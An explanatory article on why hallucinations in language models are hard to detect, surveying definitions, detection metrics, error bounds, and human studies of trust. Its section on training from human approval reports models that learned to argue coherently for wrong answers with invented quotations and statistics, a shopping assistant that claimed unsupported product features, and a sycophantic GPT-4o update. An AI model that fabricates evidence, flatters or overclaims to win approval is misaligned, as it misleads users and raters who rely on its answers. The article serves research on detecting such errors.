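# Why hallucinations in language models are hard to detect

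## What a hallucination is and what detecting one requires

A hallucination is language model output that conflicts with the user's input, the model's own earlier text, or established facts. Known cases include invented legal precedents and untrue details in news articles. A detector is any procedure that scores how likely a model's output is to contain such an error. It may search outside documents, run a statistical test on the model's own probabilities, or use a second model as a judge. Detection is hard largely because the false statements read like the true ones.

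A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a piece of a word, often three or four characters long, as Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. From the text so far the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. A sampling step picks one, usually with some randomness, the token joins the text, and the cycle repeats. For a prompt Q and an answer A made of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

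P(A | Q) = P(a₁ | Q) × P(a₂ | Q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | Q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

A language model assigns probabilities to wording. It first learns these probabilities by predicting the next word across huge amounts of text, and no statement in that text is labeled true or false, as OpenAI notes in *Why language models hallucinate*. The model therefore produces true and false sentences by the same procedure, and nothing in the finished text shows which are which.

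### Three kinds of conflict

The much-cited survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations by what the output conflicts with.

An input-conflicting hallucination departs from the user's instruction or from the material the user supplied. In the survey's example, a user asks for a summary of a few sentences about playing basketball with a friend named Hill. The model returns a passable summary but calls the friend Lucas. Adding details that are missing from the supplied material also counts. Given several paragraphs about Steve Jobs, Llama 3.1 70B named Eihei-ji as the Japanese temple to which Jobs's mentor returned, a detail that is not in those paragraphs.

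A context-conflicting hallucination contradicts what the model wrote earlier. For example, a model asked about the NBA commissioner starts with Adam Silver, but a few sentences later calls him Stern, the name of his predecessor.

A fact-conflicting hallucination contradicts established world knowledge. In the survey's example, a model is asked who the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, was, and it answers Queen Urraca of Castile. Urraca was his wife; his mother was Dulce of Barcelona. The answer names a queen from the right period and family, and gets only the relation wrong. Anyone with the original text can spot the Lucas error at a glance, but spotting this one requires knowing some medieval Portuguese history or looking it up.

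The survey gives three reasons why large language models make hallucination a harder problem than it was for earlier, single-task text generators:

- **Massive training data.** Developers train the models on trillions of tokens from the web and cannot weed out all the fabricated, outdated or biased material.
- **Versatility.** Users expect one model to work across many tasks, languages and subjects, which makes a comprehensive test hard to build. Free-form answers also often lack a single correct version to compare with.
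- **Imperceptible errors.** The false statements are plausible enough that even specialists in medicine and law struggle to pick them out.

The amount of training data mostly affects where errors come from and how hard they are to remove. Versatility and imperceptibility directly affect detection, and imperceptibility is the newest of the three. Early systems such as n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it, often produced obvious nonsense. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) notes that this made their errors easier to spot.

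Zhang and colleagues then devote most of their survey to fact conflicts, partly because earlier work on translation and summarization had already covered the other two types, and partly because fact conflicts do more damage in practical use. The most important reason for detection is that fact conflicts have no authoritative reference to check against. Plenty of databases and encyclopedias exist, but a person or program has to choose the right one for each prompt and answer.

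### Disputed borders

The survey's definition of a fact-conflicting hallucination also includes content that cannot be verified against established knowledge. The survey acknowledges that this is contentious and gives the example of an idea for a research paper, which is unverifiable but which many people would not call a hallucination. It includes all unverifiable content anyway to keep the standard clear and usable.

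Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, also count it as hallucination, under the name "factual fabrication". One of their examples is an answer that blames the construction of the Eiffel Tower for the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence. The annotation guidelines of *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for models that describe images, are similar. Under them, saying that a generic tropical beach is in Thailand counts as a hallucination, but saying that a street is in Paris does not if the Eiffel Tower is in the background.

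*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition. It labels each claim true, false or unknown, and counts an output as a hallucination only if at least one claim in it is false. The research idea example supports this definition, but the tiger example seems to call for the broader one, because a detector will probably never find a document denying that the animal exists.

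The choice of definition changes many labels. For *VISTA* (2025), a method for checking dialogue claim by claim, annotators reviewed existing datasets and disagreed with the original labels in 26.4% of turns. In 86.7% of those cases, or about 23% of all the turns they reviewed, they judged a turn unverifiable that the original dataset had marked as verifiable. Of these 52 turns, 34 contained unsupported or contradicted factual claims. The other 18 were mostly opinions or expressions of uncertainty, which a broad rule, applied mechanically, would count as hallucinations.

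Whether a wrong answer counts as a hallucination can also depend on its tone. Under the guidelines of *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task in which teams compete to detect hallucinations, a false or unsupported claim is a hallucination only if it is presented as fact, so a wrong answer given with hesitation is classed as an error instead.

A deeper disagreement is over what to measure the output against. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues for separating hallucination from factuality, and criticizes Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues for mixing the two. It defines a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with its input. A description of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist is a hallucination under this definition. But suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics after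 the 2024 Paris games, and answers Tokyo. The answer is wrong, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data.

The distinction is useful in practice because declining to answer would fix the bookstore error, while only newer information would fix the Olympics error. But applying it requires comparing answers with the model's training data, which outsiders can rarely inspect. Bang and colleagues themselves build test questions from Wikipedia because they assume most advanced models have trained on it. A reader who wants to know where the last Olympics took place is also misled whatever the error is called, which is a good reason to keep the survey's wider term when asking how people and programs catch false statements.

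Farquhar and colleagues study a subset of hallucinations they call "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. The term excludes misconceptions that the model learned in training and repeats every time, though these are still fact-conflicting hallucinations.

Two other sets of terms are common in the literature. Huang and colleagues divide hallucinations into failures of factuality, judged against the real world, and failures of faithfulness, judged against the user's input or the answer's own logic. An older pair of terms, from work on summarization and translation, is defined only in relation to a source text. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something the source cannot confirm. These terms correspond roughly to the survey's types as follows.

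| Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Measured against a source text |
|---|---|---|
| Input-conflicting | Faithfulness: instruction or context inconsistency | Intrinsic if it contradicts the source, extrinsic if it adds to it |
| Context-conflicting | Faithfulness: logical inconsistency | No clear place |
| Fact-conflicting | Factuality: contradiction or fabrication | Often no source to measure against; extrinsic where a source exists but is silent |

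The word "context" can mislead here, because a context inconsistency in Huang and colleagues' scheme is a conflict with material the user provided. It therefore belongs with the input conflicts, not with the survey's context-conflicting type. An "extrinsic" claim can also be true. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that names the right author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a date that may well be accurate but is absent from the source. Bang and colleagues instead define "extrinsic" as inconsistency with the training data.

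### Detection as a decision

Whether a sentence is a hallucination depends on which source it is checked against. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open-domain question answering might not, because it is true. Any detector therefore needs a rule for which source to use when sources conflict.

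*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) builds this dependence into its description of the task. A detector works from an input x, an output y and evidence E, which may be a source supplied with the prompt, material retrieved by a search, or world knowledge as of a stated date. Each claim in the output is supported, contradicted or left undetermined by E. The date matters because a correct answer can become outdated. Tokyo was a correct answer to the Olympics question until the Paris games.

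What the detector should do with undetermined claims depends on the criterion. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write out two criteria for an answer a and a set of reference answers R:

- **Reference faithfulness:** a is a hallucination if at least one claim in it lacks support in R.
- **Factual correctness:** a is a hallucination if at least one claim in it contradicts R, or is a specific factual claim that is untrue.

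Suppose the reference answer to the Afonso question is "Dulce of Barcelona". "Urraca of Castile" fails both criteria. "Dulce of Barcelona, who died in 1250" also fails both, since she died in 1198. But "Dulce of Barcelona, daughter of Count Ramon Berenguer IV" is true and still fails on faithfulness, because the reference does not mention her father. A faithfulness rule used to find false statements therefore also flags correct answers that give more information than the reference.

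The evidence needed to detect an input conflict is already in the prompt. A detector can compare the summary with the original, and Zhang and colleagues rate this type as relatively easy for people to identify given the source text. A context conflict contradicts the model's own earlier text, so a detector can compare the passage about Silver with the passage about Stern without knowing who runs the NBA. Both comparisons are laborious in long documents and conversations, but neither requires outside information.

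In a fact conflict, the detector is given only the question and the answer, with no evidence E to check the answer against. It can search for evidence, though the right reference can be hard to find, or it can judge the answer without any. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026), a benchmark that compares 16 detectors, takes the second approach and defines a detector as a function of the input and output alone, which returns 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a truthful one. Some of the detectors it tests use only the model's text, while others also use the model's token probabilities or internal activations. The benchmark uses reference answers to label its test cases, but a user with a new question doesn't have a reference answer.

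### Misses, false alarms and AUROC

Most detectors give each answer a risk score and flag answers that score above a chosen threshold. The miss rate is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags.

In a hypothetical example, a detector assigns risk scores to eight answers. Three are hallucinated, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. Five are correct, with scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The answer about Urraca is the hallucination scored 0.2, so it is false but rated low risk.

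| Threshold | Misses (of 3) | False alarms (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 4 |

Lowering the threshold far enough to catch Urraca means flagging four of the five correct answers. Medical tests involve the same trade-off. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* (Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki, 2024) describes a marker, similar to one measured in a blood test, that averages 80 in patients and 60 in everyone else. A cut-off of 70 misses patients who score below it. Lowering the cut-off to 65 finds more of them but also gives more healthy people a positive result.

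Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on any one threshold. The curve plots the share of hallucinations caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the chance that the detector scores a random hallucinated answer as riskier than a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the example, pairing each of the three hallucinated answers with each of the five correct ones gives 15 pairs. The hallucination scored 0.9 outranks all five correct answers, the one scored 0.7 outranks four, and Urraca outranks one. The detector therefore ranks 10 of the 15 pairs correctly, an AUROC of about 0.67.

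AUROC is an average, so it can hide how a detector performs at a particular threshold. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki warn that when the curves of two tests cross, the one with the larger area may be the worse choice at the threshold a user needs. AUROC also leaves out how common hallucinations are, which largely determines how far a user can trust a flag. Suppose the invented detector, with its threshold at 0.60, keeps the same error rates on 1,000 answers, of which 50 are hallucinated. It catches about 33 of the 50 and wrongly flags 190 of the 950 correct answers, so only about one flag in seven marks a real hallucination.

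## Why false statements come out looking like true ones

A model learns the form of an answer from many examples and the particular fact from few or none. For example, text about royal families is full of sentences like "The mother of Afonso II was Queen ...", from which the model can learn that a name comes next, that it should be a woman's, and that a medieval Iberian one fits. Far fewer sentences state who this king's mother was. Sentences about other kings' mothers hardly help, because no rule connects those names to hers.

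Urraca of Castile, whom Afonso married in 1206, fits the form well because she was queen consort of Portugal from 1211 to 1220. Dulce of Barcelona, the right answer, held the same title from 1185 to 1198. Urraca was born in 1186 or 1187 and Afonso in 1185, so the answer makes the king's mother younger than he was. It doesn't look absurd, though, because it contains no dates.

In an invented example, when the model reaches the name, it gives "Urraca" a probability of 0.5, "Dulce", the correct name, 0.3, and all other names together 0.2. Sampling then produces the true sentence about three times in ten and a false one about seven times in ten. The words before the name are the same either way, and the words after it fit whichever name was chosen. After "Urraca", the likely continuation is "of Castile", which is true of Urraca and makes the false answer look more credible.

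Questions about more obscure facts give similar results. In 2025, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the models searched the web.

| Source | Title | University and year |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
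| DeepSeek | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT, 2007 |
| Actual dissertation | Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon, 2001 |

All three invented titles would suit a thesis in Kalai's field, and the real title looks no more authentic than they do. ChatGPT also named the right university and gave a year that was off by one.

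### Why a well-trained model still makes errors

The same paper gives a mathematical argument that such errors arise even if the training text contains no falsehoods. The argument concerns base models, which have finished pretraining (the initial phase of learning to predict text) and have had no further training.

The argument links generating statements to an easier task, which is deciding whether a given statement is valid. Take all plausible statements and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The base model generates an error with probability err. Now use the same model as a judge. Half of the test statements come from the training text, which is all valid by assumption, and half are errors picked at random from E. The model accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Call the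 share of wrong verdicts err_iiv, for "is it valid". Then:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of training text that scores above the threshold, 1/|E|, and the share of the model's own output that does.

The inequality holds because each kind of mistake by the judge implies that the model generates errors. Suppose the judge accepts a tenth of all the false statements. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a tenth of what it generates.

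Suppose instead that the judge rejects true statements that make up a tenth of the training text. If δ is zero, a tenth of the model's output also falls below the threshold. True statements can fill only a little of that tenth, because there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

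A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid responses to errors is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model misjudges 10% of birthday statements and δ is 0.01, at least 2 × 0.10 − 0.005 − 0.01, or about 18%, of its answers are false. A true-or-false question has only one possible error, so the ratio is at least 1 and the inequality doesn't guarantee any minimum error rate. The paper proves a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

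A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the inequality because such a model has a large δ. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero because it penalizes the model for giving low probability to the training text, and whenever δ is above zero, scaling all the above-threshold probabilities up or down together would reduce the penalty. Pretraining therefore also discourages a model from abstaining much more often than abstentions appear in the training text.

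### Facts that appear only once

A second theorem in the paper covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. It uses the singleton rate, the share of training examples that are the only mention of their fact. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala published an earlier version, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which left out prompts and "I don't know" answers.

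The reasoning relies on an estimate by Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all. The guaranteed errors concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training data, and the birthdays mentioned only once give an estimate of how often questions about such people come up.

The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, has correction terms that are easy to overlook:

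err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a singleton rate of 20%, δ at zero and 100 million birthday statements in the training data, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%. It falls below 8% with one million statements, and with ten thousand the bound is negative, so it gives no information. At 100 million, the bound is close to the best possible, because the paper also describes a model with δ at zero that gets at most about 20.1% of questions wrong.

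The theorem probably doesn't explain the Urraca answer. Encyclopedias name Afonso's mother, so the fact is unlikely to appear only once in the training data. It seems more likely that the model confused two queens who are often mentioned near the same king. The paper also discusses sources of error unrelated to rarity. DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word before answering, reliably gets 1. Models also repeat misconceptions that are common in their training data.

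Both results assume error-free training data, and the second assumes one fixed way of writing each fact. Relaxing either assumption would probably raise the error rate, according to the paper. A more important limitation is that the results apply only to base models. A program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. In its own summary, OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since models can abstain. Models often guess instead, partly because scoring rules reward guessing.

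None of this limits what an outsider can detect. The test in the inequality compares the model's own probability with a threshold, but anyone with Kalai's birth certificate can reject a wrong date however often the model produces it. The 2023 version has even less to do with truth. *Innovation* (2026), a theory paper that builds on it, points out that a "fact" there is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

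The theorems also don't explain why the errors are plausible, since they start with a set of plausible statements and count the errors among them. That explanation has to come from the contrast between form and fact, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) draw explicitly in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*. According to the paper, facts without repeated support in the training data cause unavoidable errors, while recurring regularities such as grammar do not. A model that has learned the regularities will therefore make its remaining errors in well-formed sentences.

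### Training on human approval

A well-formed falsehood may still fail to convince anyone. In *New sources of inaccuracy*, a commentary on hallucination as a kind of misinformation, Shao (2025) writes that the persuasiveness of hallucinations is speculative and needs testing. The next section covers how often readers believe them. One common training method, however, rewards models for being more convincing.

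In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Whether an answer is true affects the ratings only to the extent that the raters know the facts or look them up.

A short calculation shows the problem. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that raters approve, and w the share of wrong answers that they approve. The overall approval rate is:

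approval = c × t + (1 − c) × w

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. Raising accuracy to 75% would lift approval to 70%. Making the wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 60% of them would raise approval, and therefore the reward, by the same amount with no gain in accuracy.

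In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether this happens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. One version was trained with a reward model based on human judgments of this kind of task, and another with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots. They also trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B to write programs, rewarding it for programs that passed two simple tests.

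The researchers then hired 35 people to judge answers in the reading task and 10 students to judge programs in the programming task. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task. They had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

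| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) uses this drop to argue that a flawed reward can tip a model into a persuasive style. Wen and colleagues compute the last column only on questions that both versions got wrong, so it compares how convincing the errors were. This column is the judges' miss rate, as defined in the previous section, and it rose by 18 to 24 points.

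The judges' comments help explain the rise. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent. In one, the model began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. It also made up evidence, some of it nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF it still made up evidence, but its arguments were coherent. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the statistics convinced the judge. The model's programs also became harder to read, and the wrong ones passed the judges' tests more often.

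In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems with the reading experiment. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the model saw fewer than 500 during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the language model usually couldn't find the right answer. The reward models did not see the passages at all, so they could only score how good the argument sounded.

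When Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-reward version with full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the new model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on something other than the truncation. They didn't repeat the human judgments or retrain the programming model, though they found that about 30% of the programming problems were cut short too.

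Wen's team replied in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argue that truncation is common in popular training software. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real raters with limited time cannot check a long article.

The human judgments are still good evidence about the models that Wen and colleagues trained, because the judges had the passages and still approved more wrong answers. But given the critique, it is hard to treat the size of the effect as typical of RLHF. When the model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognize it, training rewards correct answers. The original setup seems closer to training on questions that neither the model nor its raters can answer, which is often the case with obscure factual questions.

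A later experiment supports the same conclusion, though it used a different reward. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping assistants in 3,600 scenarios. In a third of them, the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. In another third it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the rest it left the matter open. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

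| Assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the share of answers that admitted uncertainty when the information was missing fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. With the three situations equally common, about 73% of the positive claims were supported by the assistant's information before training, and only about 39% were afterward. A customer who reads "yes, it has 5G" therefore learns much less from that answer than before training.

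The researchers also estimated the model's "beliefs" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the same feature. These probabilities changed much less than the model's claims did, so the training seems mainly to have weakened the link between the two. A later section covers whether detectors can use such internal estimates. The experiment did not measure whether customers were fooled, and its training goal of satisfying users immediately is cruder than the goals most developers set.

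Still, something similar has happened in a commercial product. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made it extremely sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful". *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out theoretical conditions under which preference data skews the reward and the skewed reward makes the model's behavior drift.

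RLHF also removes errors. OpenAI cites evidence that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which raters can often recognize. Removing recognizable errors could make the remaining ones harder to spot on average, even if no single error becomes more convincing. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 60 are obvious and 40 subtle, and training removes 50 of the obvious ones. The total falls by half, but the subtle share rises from 40% to 80%. The programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment changed partly in this way, with fewer of the common mistakes that people check for first.

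### Whether surface clues have disappeared

Zhang and colleagues argue that because language models now write so well, detecting hallucinations that conflict with the input or context can no longer rely on "simple superficial patterns". For hallucinations that conflict with facts, they call for more sources of knowledge to check against.

The older n-gram models did leave such patterns. A trigram model, the dominant kind in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the previous two. An example in OpenAI's paper uses the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", which should end with "her mind" and "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model must give "her" the same probability, q, each time. If those are the only two possible endings, it is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first sentence and q in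 the second, which averages to one half whatever q is. Anyone who speaks English can see these mistakes without knowing anything about the people involved.

However, clues like this showed that a sentence was badly made, not that it was false. A trigram model could also produce a grammatical falsehood. Bad grammar was a useful warning because the weaknesses that caused it also caused errors of content. As models improved, the grammatical mistakes went away faster than the factual ones, so good grammar was no longer much reason to trust an answer.

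The change was also less sudden than the survey's phrase suggests. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier systems could already produce errors indistinguishable from reality, though often only in narrow fields such as translation and summarization. They see the wide range of subjects as new. A direct test of the claim would give the same readers errors from older and newer systems on the same task, but they cite no such test when they make the claim. The finding that inconsistent arguments became consistent after RLHF is closer to a direct comparison, but it comes from one small model and a disputed training setup.

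Some patterns remain but are visible only across many answers. Chandna and colleagues ran the pre-RLHF version of the reading model that Wen's team had released and found that it chose option B 88.5% of the time, which Wen's team had not known. Each answer came with its own argument about its own passage, so a judge who saw only one answer could not have noticed the pattern.

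## How often people notice

People who see only a chatbot's answers to difficult questions, and can't check them, accept about half of the wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates a model's answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the problem and the answer accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers and 60.4% of the correct ones, so they did little better than chance.

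The share of false answers that people miss, here 54.2%, is hard to interpret without the share of true answers they wrongly flag, here 39.6%. Some experiments show participants only false answers, so they can't measure the second rate. If a warning lowers trust in such an experiment, it may have helped people spot errors or just made them suspicious of everything.

### Credibility, truth and authorship

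Researchers measure readers' reactions in several ways, and a result on one measure often doesn't carry over to another.

A credibility rating measures how trustworthy a reader finds a text or its source. Tone affects the rating, and a reader can trust a chatbot in general while doubting one particular date. A truth judgment is a reader's verdict on a particular answer or claim, such as whether Urraca was the mother of Afonso II. Researchers can compare truth judgments with the facts to calculate a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, but they can't get either rate from credibility ratings.

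A reader who always recognizes chatbot writing can't use that skill to find the false answers among a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot wrote the true ones too. That skill would detect hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

Some experiments record what people do with a chatbot's answer, such as adopting it as their own or opening another website first. This is closer to ordinary use than asking people to rate the answer.

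### Subtle errors and obvious ones

Readers notice some hallucinations, especially major ones. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 people rate the accuracy of answers that were genuine, contained a minor hallucination or contained a major one. On average, participants rated the genuine answers as most accurate and the major hallucinations as least accurate. Participants who were warned that the content might be inaccurate were better at detecting hallucinations, and their ratings of the genuine answers did not change significantly.

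A year later, *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether search results help people notice hallucinations. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote genuine, subtly wrong and more obviously wrong answers to 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each of the 560 participants rated nine answers, three of each type, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). A control group saw only the questions and answers. Another group also saw the top three Google results for each question, and the rest had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of it.

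| Average accuracy rating (1–5) | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine answer | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucination | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Without search results, minor hallucinations scored only 0.32 points below genuine answers. The gap grew to 0.62 points when the researchers supplied results and to 0.74 when participants searched for themselves.

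A rough conversion to AUROC makes these gaps easier to compare with the automatic detectors in later sections. It assumes that participants' average ratings follow a bell curve with the reported spread. In the control group, one participant's average rating for genuine answers would then be higher than another's for minor hallucinations about 63% of the time, and higher than another's for major hallucinations about 80% of the time. For participants who searched, the figures are about 75% and 88%. The AUROC for single answers would be lower, because averaging over three answers evens out some of the noise.

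A high rating doesn't always mean that a person missed the error. A subtly wrong answer may be mostly true, so someone who spots the error could still reasonably give it a 3 or a 4. Participants in the control group were less confident in their ratings of minor hallucinations (3.53 out of 5) than in their ratings of genuine answers (3.91) or major hallucinations (3.74), so some may have had doubts they couldn't pin down. The models wrote these errors on request, and such errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own.

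### Answers that come with reasons

Chatbots rarely give only an answer, and many now show a reasoning trace, which is the text a model generates while working toward its answer, or a summary of it. Palod and colleagues tested whether these help. They assigned 25 people to each of five conditions, gave everyone eight problems and paid $0.25 for each correct verdict.

| Shown with the problem | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
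|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Participants who saw reasoning traces accepted about 15 points more of the correct answers than with the answer alone, and no more of the wrong ones. These results don't really support the paper's abstract, which describes the traces as persuasive but not informative and reports that they increase acceptance of answers whether or not the answers are correct. Overall accuracy with the traces was 60.4%, the same as with arguments for and against. Participants accepted more wrong answers than with the answer alone only when they saw a one-sided argument, and the difference was less than four points.

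With 25 people judging four wrong answers each, every percentage in the last column is based on about 100 verdicts. The standard error of the difference between two conditions is therefore about 7 points, and probably more because each person gave several verdicts. The arguments for and against may well help, but a drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is too small to show that they do. It is more certain that people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers in every condition. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, judges who had the relevant passage in front of them approved nearly as large a share of wrong answers, before approval training made the model's errors more convincing.

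Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they rated the trace as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but only 35.6% when they rated it as unhelpful. Their verdicts were less accurate when they found the trace helpful (55.8% right) than when they found it unhelpful (66.7% right). A reader who can't solve the problem has little reason to reject a wrong answer that is clearly explained.

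In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that the truth had no consistent advantage when chatbots tried to persuade people. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue either for it or against it. The chatbots substantially raised belief in the theory when they argued for it and substantially lowered belief when they argued against it. Participants rated the chatbots that argued for the theory as more informative than those that argued against it.

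These chatbots were misleading people on purpose, which is different from hallucinating. Truth also still had some advantages, as arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes of belief than arguing for one, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguing for one. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. But that instruction works only where the model can identify which of its claims are accurate, and it often can't do this when it hallucinates.

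### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A wrong answer from a chatbot does the most damage when it replaces a right answer or an admission of ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured both effects in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions that would mislead the model, and it answered wrongly almost every time.

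In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those with access to it declined only 6%. Some requests to the live model had failed, so the researchers repeated the experiment with prerecorded answers, and the figures were 44% and 3%. The three later experiments added financial incentives. Some participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table below shows the results of the fourth experiment, which reminded them of these terms at every question. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

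| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Under the payment rule, a participant who declined every question would break even. At the average rates in the table, a participant without AI would lose about $0.03 over the six questions, and one with AI would lose about $0.36.

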